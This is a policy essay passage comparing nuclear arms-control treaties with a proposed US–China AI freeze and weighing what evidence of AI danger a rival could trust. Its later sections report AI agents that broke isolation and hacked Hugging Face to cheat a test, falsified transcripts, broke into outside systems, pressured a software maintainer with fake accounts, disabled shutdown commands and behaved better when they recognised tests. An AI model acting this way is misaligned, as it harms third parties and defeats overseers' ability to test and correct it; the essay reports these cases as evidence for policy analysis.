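Seventeen years later the leaders offered a much smaller measure and acted on it at once. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In the treaty's preamble, which the National Archives reproduces, they named two dangers, the arms race and radioactive contamination of the environment. The second danger was plain to ordinary people, because scientists had by then traced fallout from the tests into milk and children's teeth.

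The three governments kept their stockpiles and the right to test underground, as long as no radioactive debris left their territory. They had already exploded more than 500 devices between them and had learned most of what they could from atmospheric tests. The United States alone later carried out several hundred more tests underground. A country preparing its first bomb would find it harder and more expensive to start with underground tests.

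On 31 July 1963, China's government called the Partial Test Ban Treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as quoted in a hostile report of the time in Taiwan Today. It said that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and constrain every other country. It also made a counter-offer, set out in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, that all countries renounce and destroy their nuclear weapons. The first steps would be to remove foreign bases, create nuclear-free zones in four regions, ban trade in the weapons and the data for making them, and end all tests, including underground ones. Two days later, Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to every head of government in *Letter to All Government Heads* (Zhou, 1963).

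China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, less than fifteen months after its statement. That day the Chinese government (1964) repeated the charge of fraud and added that it would not have needed the bomb if other countries had accepted complete prohibition. That explanation is hard to believe, because its foreign minister had told German journalists in 1958 that China would make atomic bombs. Also, nobody could have carried out the counter-offer soon, so China gave up nothing by making it.

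The complaint about being tied down was better founded than the leaders admitted. In August 1963 the State Department dismissed as propaganda the claim that the Americans and Soviets were colluding to keep China from getting the bomb, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. Yet a month earlier President Kennedy had instructed his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, so there was no joint plan, but the United States had wanted one. The Soviet government also tried to discourage China, telling it in a statement that two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy without solving anything, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*.

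France refused too, although it was an American ally and had tested its first bomb in 1960. Two days before the Chinese statement, President Charles de Gaulle said the treaty had little practical importance because the United States and the Soviet Union could still destroy the world. He said France would go on building its own arsenal. Kennedy had offered to discuss help that might make French tests in the atmosphere unnecessary, but de Gaulle turned him down. France did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, and it exploded its first over the Pacific in 1968.

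More than a hundred other states joined. Most had no bomb to test and no plans to build one, so they gave up nothing by joining, and the treaty protected them from fallout from other countries' tests. India, which had called for an end to testing since 1954, was among the early signatories. Fallout fell sharply afterwards, so the treaty dealt with at least one of the dangers the leaders had named. France and China refused to sign, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1974 and China after 1980, and both now keep to the treaty's terms, as *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes.

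### The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968

Unlike the test ban, which applied the same rule to everybody, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has one rule for states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 and another for everyone else. The privileged group is the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their civil nuclear industry. The danger named in the preamble is nuclear war, which would devastate all mankind and which the spread of nuclear weapons would make more likely.

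In return, the states without nuclear weapons got access to peaceful nuclear technology and Article VI, under which every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline for disarming. The five nuclear-weapon states could also keep improving their weapons while the other members had to go without, so the treaty is more unequal than an AI freeze that also stops the leader.

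The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, even though it let the leading powers keep their arsenals. For most members, those arsenals were not the main consideration. A medium-sized country that agreed not to build nuclear weapons got some assurance, backed by inspections, that its neighbours would do the same. That was worth having whatever the superpowers did. Many members were also allies whom the United States or the Soviet Union had promised to defend.

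India had neither advantage. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, that test forced Indians to debate openly for the first time whether to build their own. In 1965 India asked for a treaty without discrimination. It refused to sign the one it was offered, and tested one device in 1974 and five more in May 1998.

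Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended India's 1998 nuclear tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), published in the American journal Foreign Affairs. He argued that if nuclear deterrence keeps Western countries safe, nobody has explained why it would not do the same for India. He found that countries that have nuclear weapons or are protected by an ally's covered most of the world outside Africa and southern Asia, and he called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He wrote that India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

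Singh was especially bitter that in 1995, when the NPT's 25-year term ran out, its members extended the treaty forever and without conditions. He thought this made five states' possession of nuclear weapons permanently legitimate, and he wrote that India could otherwise have lived with keeping the option of building a bomb without openly building one. An AI freeze that might last for decades, with no settled terms for ending it, would invite the same complaint.

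Others thought Singh's principle was a cover for less noble reasons. Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traces the decision to test to a consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. A writer in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, pointed out that India's relations with China had been improving and that India's own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". India's choice to join the nuclear powers also casts doubt on its principled objection to their privilege.

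However, India's record on chemical weapons gives Singh's argument some support. He notes that India was an original party to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, which apply equally to everyone. Under the chemical convention, India declared a stockpile and had destroyed it by 2009. India therefore gave up weapons it already held under an equal treaty, though it would not give up its nuclear option under an unequal one. Chemical weapons were, admittedly, much less important.

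### Whether the nuclear powers kept their side

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Most of the cuts resulted from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. More than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, all five recognized nuclear powers still have their weapons and are modernizing them.

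The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, not Article VI. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus. Nuclear powers had blocked the two previous documents, the United States in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East and Russia in 2022 over a Ukrainian power station that it was occupying.

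The failed draft would have done little for the states still waiting for disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), over four weeks negotiators removed or weakened the first version's criticism of expanding arsenals, its calls for a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not mean nuclear powers can keep their weapons indefinitely. In *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (Arms Control Association, 2026), experts who attended blamed the five nuclear powers for the lack of any meaningful new step.

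The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the five nuclear powers not to assume that other states would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs. So far, most of the other states have kept them. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 2003, and members emphasized their general support for the treaty at the 2026 conference. The states without nuclear weapons are disappointed with progress on disarmament under Article VI, but they still value their neighbours' restraint.

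### India and the 1996 test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to complete the ban that the leading powers had begun in 1963 by extending it to all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. This was intended to slow the arms race by making new weapons harder to develop. India had first called for such a ban and took part in the negotiations for two and a half years, but then refused to sign.

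India's ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, objected that the ban prohibited test explosions but still let states improve their weapons. Experienced states could keep refining theirs with computer simulations, laboratory experiments and small tests that stop short of a chain reaction. Singh puts the five nuclear powers' tests by then at over 2,000, while India had carried out one. Because simulations depend on data from past tests, this permission was worth far more to the United States than to India. Ghose also wanted the ban tied to a timetable for disarmament, which the nuclear powers refused to give.

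Her technical point was partly right. The United States has used these methods to keep its old warheads reliable without testing them, but most weapons scientists doubt that they could make a radically new design trustworthy. A cap on computing power for AI would leave a similar gap unless the treaty also banned research, because the state with more researchers and more past experiments would probably find more algorithmic improvements.

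The negotiators added a clause that keeps the treaty from coming into force until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. Singh called the clause coercive because it pressured a state that had already said no, and he found it galling that China had insisted on it. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and India tested nuclear weapons twenty months later. The treaty has still not come into force. India has not ratified it, nor have the United States and China, which both signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

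In *The Pralay Mythology*, an Outlook India interview about Indian nuclear policy, one speaker says India had no intention of going along with the ban. He recalls that when India co-sponsored a resolution on it with the United States, the Indian foreign secretary was telling people to expect no treaty for at least a decade. On this account, India supported the ban while it seemed far off, then objected to the terms once a treaty became likely.

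### Who joined and who refused

| Offer | Danger named | What the leaders kept | What they gave up | Who refused or left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ratios, 1922 | Cost of a naval race, risk of war | A five-to-three margin over Japan | Ships and new Pacific bases, at once | Japan joined, gave notice in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic war | Bombs and know-how until controls worked | All of these, at no stated date | Soviet Union |
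| Partial test ban, 1963 | Fallout, arms race | Stockpiles, underground tests | All other tests, at once | China, France |
| NPT, 1968 | Nuclear war through the spread of weapons | Their arsenals | A promise to negotiate, with no deadline for disarming | India, Pakistan, Israel; North Korea left |
| Full test ban, 1996 | Arms race | Arsenals, research without explosions | All test explosions, though the ban is not in force | India, Pakistan, North Korea |

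Most states that had no weapons programme joined these unequal arrangements, and the states closest to catching up stayed out. The Soviet Union tested a bomb within three years of refusing the Baruch Plan. China did so within fifteen months of denouncing the partial test ban, and India within two years of rejecting the comprehensive test ban. These governments were deciding whether to give up something they nearly had. Their refusals fit the simple model of the trailing state's choice, in which a state with a high chance of catching up is likely to refuse.

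If the same holds for AI, the number of countries that endorse a freeze will be weak evidence of whether China would. A hundred governments with no prospect of building the most capable systems might sign because they would give up little and be safer. Their support would be worth having, and it would be some evidence that others besides the leader took the danger seriously, but it would not show that the terms were fair to the one state giving up a real chance of building those systems.

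Some states that were able to build nuclear weapons still joined the NPT, including West Germany, Japan and Sweden. West Germany and Japan had an American promise of protection, and Sweden judged that it would be safer if nobody in its region had the weapons. South Africa had built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991, when the wars on its borders were ending and white rule was about to end. Most of the states that refused to join faced a nuclear-armed rival and had no protector they trusted. China is in a similar position on AI, because the leader is its rival and no other country can protect it.

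Several of the refusers changed their minds about the rules after they had caught up. France and China joined the NPT in 1992 as recognized nuclear powers. China, which in 1963 had wanted every nuclear weapon destroyed, was pressing India to accept a test ban in 1996. Two months after its own tests, India was offering to make its new moratorium legally binding, and Singh remarked that it already met the test ban treaty's basic obligation. These states had asked for equal treatment and became more cooperative when they had something closer to it, though a cynic will say that their principles lasted only as long as they were behind.

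The timing of the leaders' sacrifices may also matter. The leaders gave something up immediately in 1922 and 1963, but in 1946 they promised to do so later. Japan signed in 1922 and the Soviet Union refused in 1946, as one would expect if trailing states discount promises. But China and France refused in 1963, so even an immediate sacrifice was not enough when it left the gap that mattered to them.

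### How far the record carries over to AI

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent, since four concern the same weapon and most involve the same few states. Every state that refused also had reasons unrelated to fairness. Stalin wanted the bomb before anyone offered him terms, de Gaulle wanted France to be a great power, and India shared a border with China. We can't know whether a fairer offer would have succeeded in any of these cases.

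In each of the nuclear cases, the danger was real and a leader stood to gain from other states' restraint, so the record does not support a simple version of either position. The secret instructions Kennedy sent to Moscow while his negotiators were working to end fallout from nuclear tests show that his government had both motives in the same month.

Nuclear weapons also differ from advanced AI because, like battleships, they stay under their owners' control. Both the leading powers and the states trying to catch up could therefore believe that having their own bombs would protect them. Singh's argument that deterrence would work for India as well as for the West assumes a weapon its owner can control, so it does not apply to an AI system that neither Washington nor Beijing could control.

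Fallout is the closest nuclear parallel to loss of control, since it drifted back over the countries that produced it. It was also the danger that led the leading nuclear powers to stop atmospheric testing themselves, immediately and under the same rule as everyone else. A shared fear of losing control of AI might have the same effect. But a Chinese government that expected to keep control of its systems would see the freeze much as India saw the comprehensive test ban, and the nuclear record gives little reason to think it would sign.

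## What evidence of danger a trailing state could accept

American companies have the most capable AI, so they usually see new kinds of dangerous behaviour first. They and their government may also gain if China believes the danger is great enough to justify a freeze. China can't repeat many of their observations, because it has neither the models nor the computing power.

In September, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said that American developers may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026). He thought Chinese companies might need to speed up until they "could also feel the risks". Huawei would benefit from this because it sells the chips they would need. But Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also thinks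 people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things.

Xu's remedy is bad. If a trailing state accepts only what it has seen in its own laboratories, it has to build potentially dangerous systems to find out whether they are dangerous. By the time it was convinced, it might have caught up with the leader or had the accident the freeze was meant to prevent.

### What makes a rival's warning believable

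A warning is more believable when it hurts whoever gives it. A company that admits its AI broke into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits and nervous customers. American state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after one such admission, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But an admission that costs OpenAI money might still help American diplomats argue for a freeze, and it also advertises the power of the company's models.

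A trailing state needs much less trust if it can reproduce the result on its own models. A failure to reproduce it is hard to interpret, though. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs, a laboratory that runs it 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing the misbehavior. A weaker model may also behave well only because it lacks the ability to misbehave in the same way.

Joint assessment helps when the evidence is too complicated for a government to judge alone. Chinese scientists who had seen the raw records could tell Beijing whether the Americans had left anything out. Scientists from both countries would have to be free to report what they found.

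A past incident is better evidence than a forecast, because other people may have their own records of it and nobody has to accept a theory about future AI to believe it happened. But past incidents have been small, so inferring a global catastrophe from them still requires a forecast.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages. Around 700 of them, the swarm that later alarmed Amodei, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this to learn how the test worked so that they could cheat.

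This is good evidence by most of these standards. It was a real event, it embarrassed OpenAI, and another company was the victim. The Chinese science writer Fang Shimin (2026) says in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* that Hugging Face discovered the break-in and told OpenAI. OpenAI could hardly have invented the story alone.

The inquiry is harder for an outsider to rely on. OpenAI published 37 pages of its own findings on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another American safety organization, published 91 pages the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three outside researchers had spent six days at the company. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, excluded earlier incidents and kept the right to remove non-public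 information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from what it notes in the text.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses. The records were so long that its researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

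A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, an online version of the report, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access American air-crash investigators have. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside each company would help with the shortage of time. It would help less if the Chinese government didn't trust the evaluators, and an American company is unlikely to give a Chinese scientist an employee's access.

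### Incidents at Anthropic and the British government's institute

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. A sceptic could blame the people who made that mistake, but Anthropic also blamed the models, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

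The disclosures were awkward because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), its prospectus warned investors about "existential" dangers. That warning is weaker evidence than it seems, since American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks and lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

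In a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute reports that when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

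The institute was reporting on a test it had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, which did not help its reputation. It could also repeat the experiment under different conditions, whereas METR could not repeat the whole July attack. But China can't repeat the experiment without access to Mythos 5, and the institute is British, which ties it to a US ally.

Several independent reports are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is as great as the Americans say, and that each report is three times as likely if they are right than if they are wrong. One report should raise the official's estimate to 43%, and four independent reports should raise it to 95%. Four accounts of the same event would leave it near 43%. The reports of 2026 fall somewhere between these cases. They come from different organizations, but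 those organizations are all American or British, and most of the incidents happened during hacking tests. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Chinese state media have treated the incidents as real. Chen's Global Times article criticized American policy towards China, but it also reported Anthropic's four break-ins as signs that advanced systems can exceed the limits their developers set.

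### What Chinese officials and laboratories have found

The best evidence that China can accept this kind of warning is its own risk framework. The government issued a new version in Jinan on 14 September, the day the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The text comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

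TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive their testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It describes models that disabled a shutdown command, and others that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It also reports signs that AI is beginning to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and says people need to watch whether this will go beyond human control.

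TC260 credits "industry reports" for these examples and names no company. The last example closely resembles what happened at OpenAI, so Chinese officials seem willing to use American evidence in their own rules. China did not adopt these ideas in response to Amodei's proposal. The Carnegie Endowment found growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 version, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework already called for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

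Parts of the new framework go against China's interests. It says that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy, although Chinese companies depend heavily on releasing such models. Other parts suit China well. TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" among the risks to AI safety and makes innovation the first priority. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and Beijing than people might assume, but it concerns the danger, not the pace of AI development.

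The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further on 16 November. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down.

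Chinese researchers have also run their own tests. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University reported that two openly available models could make working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials, and one from the Chinese company Alibaba succeeded in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do it, so the tests measured whether they could copy themselves, not whether they would without being told to. Anyone with the same models could check the result.

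The Shanghai AI Laboratory produced a more reassuring result in July 2025. It tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of severe risk, including cyberattacks, deception and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed the laboratory's red lines, though many reached its warning zone for persuasion. However, the incidents of 2026 involved much more capable systems than the ones it tested.

Chinese models have shown more recent signs of trouble. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to an American security company, and that a paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". The DeepSeek paper is likely to count for more in Beijing. But American and British officials have been able to test Kimi K3 closely because Moonshot published the model itself. China cannot examine the strongest American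 models in the same way, although the most worrying reports are about them.

### Scientists who assess the danger together

Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some systems already deceived their developers, and asked governments to set red lines that others could verify. Their agreement shows that concern about losing control of AI isn't limited to one country. But they sign these statements as individuals, and people who attend such meetings are probably more worried than their colleagues.

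More than 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads. Its second edition, published in February 2026, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results harder to trust. Time reported that China backed this edition and the United States declined to.

The United States also opposed the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, which the American delegate called an overreach. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has two Chinese and two American members, who are meant to serve independently of their governments, and it covers only non-military uses of AI. China would have good reason to be annoyed if Washington later asked it to accept the science while still refusing to help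 assess it.

Neither body could settle the matter at present anyway, because both mainly review published research.

| Evidence | Did it hurt whoever reported it? | Could Chinese scientists repeat it? | Who assessed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, OpenAI | Not with the same models | OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
| Four break-ins by Claude | Yes, Anthropic | Not with the same models | Anthropic |
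| British test of Mythos 5 | Yes, the institute | Only with Anthropic's help | The institute and Anthropic |
| Fudan's copying tests | Slightly | Yes | Chinese researchers |
| International AI Safety Report | No | In part | Experts from many countries |

Most of the evidence that China could check for itself comes from weaker models, while the most alarming evidence comes from companies it can't inspect. The incidents so far give a trailing state good reason to believe that developers can lose control of agents for several days, but it can't tell from them how likely a catastrophe is.

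### Reasons to doubt the danger

Experts disagree widely about the danger. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%. In September, 22 AI researchers warned in a joint paper that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and, at worst, end in human extinction. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, replied that AI does not run out of control, according to 김 (2026, *AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다*). Huang has a financial interest, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

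Fang reports that even the head of Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, thinks people exaggerate the danger, and that he compared listening to AI developers about it to hearing about global warming from someone who sells air conditioners. Hugging Face depends on open models, which strict rules might limit.

How much this disagreement matters depends on what a state would give up by accepting a freeze. In the earlier model, one trailing state needed the freeze to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point, and a more confident one needed a cut of more than 16 points. The first could accept a freeze even if it thought the risk was much lower than the 10% that Anthropic's researcher estimates. The second should refuse even if that estimate is right, unless it thinks the catastrophe would be far worse than the model assumed.

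President Trump has been one of the most prominent sceptics. In September he called fears of extinction a "hoax", The News International reports, and Chen quotes him calling the critics "very negative forces" and saying their scenarios would not happen. He told the United Nations that he would encourage AI and not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). By 20 November he was saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

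A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should believe a warning that the American president had dismissed. But the president's dismissal also counts against the pretext objection, at least for September, because a government that wanted to use the danger as an excuse for holding China back would hardly have told the world there was no danger.

Another difficulty is whether people inside the companies can speak freely. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting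 its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with it.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to control what its staff tell an evaluator. But if researchers fear for their jobs when they talk to METR, its future reports will be less useful to everyone, and a government that already suspects the Americans of hiding things will be the first to discount them.

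### How scientists settled the facts about fallout

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear fallout in the 1950s. The countries that tested the bombs knew the most about them and had reasons to play down the harm. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the fishermen died that September. The US Atomic Energy Commission at first played down the danger, but in February 1955 it admitted that the test had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

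That December the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Its 15 members included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, as well as India, Egypt, Sweden and Japan. American officials hoped that a scientific study would reduce the demand for a test ban. Governments chose the scientists, so nobody could call them neutral, but each bloc had scientists on the committee who could challenge the other's figures.

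Any country could also test its own rain, soil, milk and bones for strontium-90, a radioactive substance produced by nuclear explosions, so the Soviet Union didn't have to trust American figures and India didn't have to trust either country's.

In its first report, in August 1958, the committee agreed that fallout had spread around the world and that even small doses of radiation might cause genetic damage. It could not agree on how many people would fall ill, because nobody knew whether there was a dose below which radiation did no harm. Fallout might cause no leukaemia if there was such a dose, and thousands of cases if there wasn't. The average dose from fallout was small compared with natural radiation, but the people who received it had no choice.

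The Soviet delegation wanted the report to conclude that tests should stop immediately. The majority said only that stopping the contamination would benefit health, and left the decision to governments. Americans could still argue that the risk was small and the weapons necessary, and the Soviet government that the risk was intolerable, but both were arguing about the same measurements.

A second group of scientists studied whether anyone could detect a secret test. Experts from eight countries, four from each bloc, met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed on a worldwide network of about 170 land stations and 10 ships, which would have a good chance of detecting explosions of 1 to 5 kilotons. The network would be less reliable for underground tests, because each year it would record perhaps 20 to 100 tremors as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion without being able to tell whether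 they were earthquakes or tests. Inspectors might have to visit those sites.

The experts left governments to decide who would staff the stations, how many inspections to allow and who could order them. Their work prompted President Eisenhower to offer to negotiate a test ban the day after they finished.

Their agreement had relied heavily on a single American underground explosion, and it broke down when new evidence arrived. The United States carried out more explosions that October, found that the signals were weaker than expected, and told the Soviet negotiators in January 1959 that secret tests would be harder to identify. The Soviet side suspected an excuse for demanding more inspections. American scientists then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A second meeting of experts ended in open disagreement in December 1959,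 and in 1963 the three governments left underground tests out of their ban. An American experiment in a salt dome confirmed the muffling effect in 1966. The Americans had been broadly right, but they had produced the evidence alone and it had favoured their position.

Fallout is an encouraging precedent for AI because it shows that rival governments can agree on facts when each can take its own measurements. But loss of control can't be physically sampled as fallout could, and the scientists of the 1950s were measuring harm that had already reached everyone. They also had more time. Nine years passed between the *Lucky Dragon* incident and the 1963 treaty, whereas Amodei feared that a far more destructive swarm might be possible within 6 to 12 months.

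### When proof of danger also helps a rival

Japanese chemists found uranium-237 in the ash from the *Lucky Dragon*. From this the physicist Joseph Rotblat, working in Britain, deduced that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium, a design the United States had not made public. Other countries had therefore learned something about how to build the bomb from the evidence that it was dangerous.

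The same can happen with AI. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, to protect its intellectual property, allowed METR to publish only 30. More excerpts would have let outsiders judge the agents' motives better, but they might also have helped competitors, who can train models on that kind of text. Similarly, the most convincing way for a laboratory to prove that its model can design a weapon is to show a design that works.

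Safety research can make models more capable. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organization that promotes talks on AI safety, warns that companies may first use interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to improve performance. The Center for American Progress still wants both countries to publish their latest work on alignment and control, because it thinks this gives nobody a lasting advantage. That is probably too optimistic, since a model that reliably does what its users want is also a better product. A leader that published the work anyway would be giving up some of its advantage, which might make its warnings more believable.

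The think tank also wanted American officials to give their Chinese counterparts a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. This would take little effort, but the Chinese side would still be hearing an American account. Joint testing would give it more evidence. In its August post on terms for talks, the state broadcaster had itself suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI that could cause serious harm.

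The two countries could begin with open models, which both already have, so neither would reveal anything about its best systems. They could then write a set of tests together, run them separately on their own stronger models and exchange only the results. If one side doubted a result, its scientists could watch the test being repeated on a computer cut off from outside networks and leave with only the score. In tests on biological weapons, the testers could record whether a model's answer was correct without showing the answer to the other side. Miailhe suggests starting with monitoring incidents, and the channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September could carry some of that information. Thorbecke points out that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly.

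Developers might train their models to pass the agreed tests, so the testers would need to keep some questions secret and change them often. Models that recognize when they are being tested would be a harder problem. Joint testing would also cover only the models each side chose to submit, and the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

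## What self-restraint by the leader would show

A trailing state that can't examine the leader's strongest models can still watch what the leader does about them. If American officials and companies really think the next systems may be uncontrollable, they should be willing to give something up to avoid building them. In this section, a leader is *sincere* if it would keep to a freeze that bound its own companies as tightly as its rival's, and *insincere* if it wants only the rival to stop.

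### Why a costly act persuades more than a speech

Suppose a trailing state thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is sincere. The leader's president then makes a speech about the danger AI poses to every country. A sincere leader would make that speech 90% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time, because a speech requires giving up very little and might get the rival to slow down. Out of 100 possible leaders, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 56 of the 70 insincere ones make the speech. Since only 27 of those 83 are sincere, the trailing state should raise its estimate from 30% to only about 33%.

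Suppose the leader lets its rival's inspectors into its data centres before asking for anything in return, and that a sincere leader would do this 80% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time. If 30 of every 100 leaders are sincere, 24 sincere leaders and 7 insincere ones would admit inspectors, so the estimated chance that this leader is sincere rises from 30% to about 77%. If the trailing state asks for inspections and the leader declines, the estimate should instead fall to about 9%.

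*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes two kinds of costly signal. A government *sinks costs* when it takes a loss immediately, whatever happens later, as when it mobilizes an army. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to take a loss only if it goes back on its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish it for breaking. Fearon was writing about threats, but both methods also work for promises of restraint. A company that deletes a finished model has sunk a cost, and a legislature that bans large training runs has tied the government's hands.

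Tying its hands burdens an honest government very little. Suppose a leader could gain 20 by breaking a freeze, and a law sets a penalty of 30 for doing so. A leader that complies never incurs the penalty, while one that cheats ends up 10 worse off. But this works only if the breach would be detected. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected penalty is 15, which is less than the gain from cheating.

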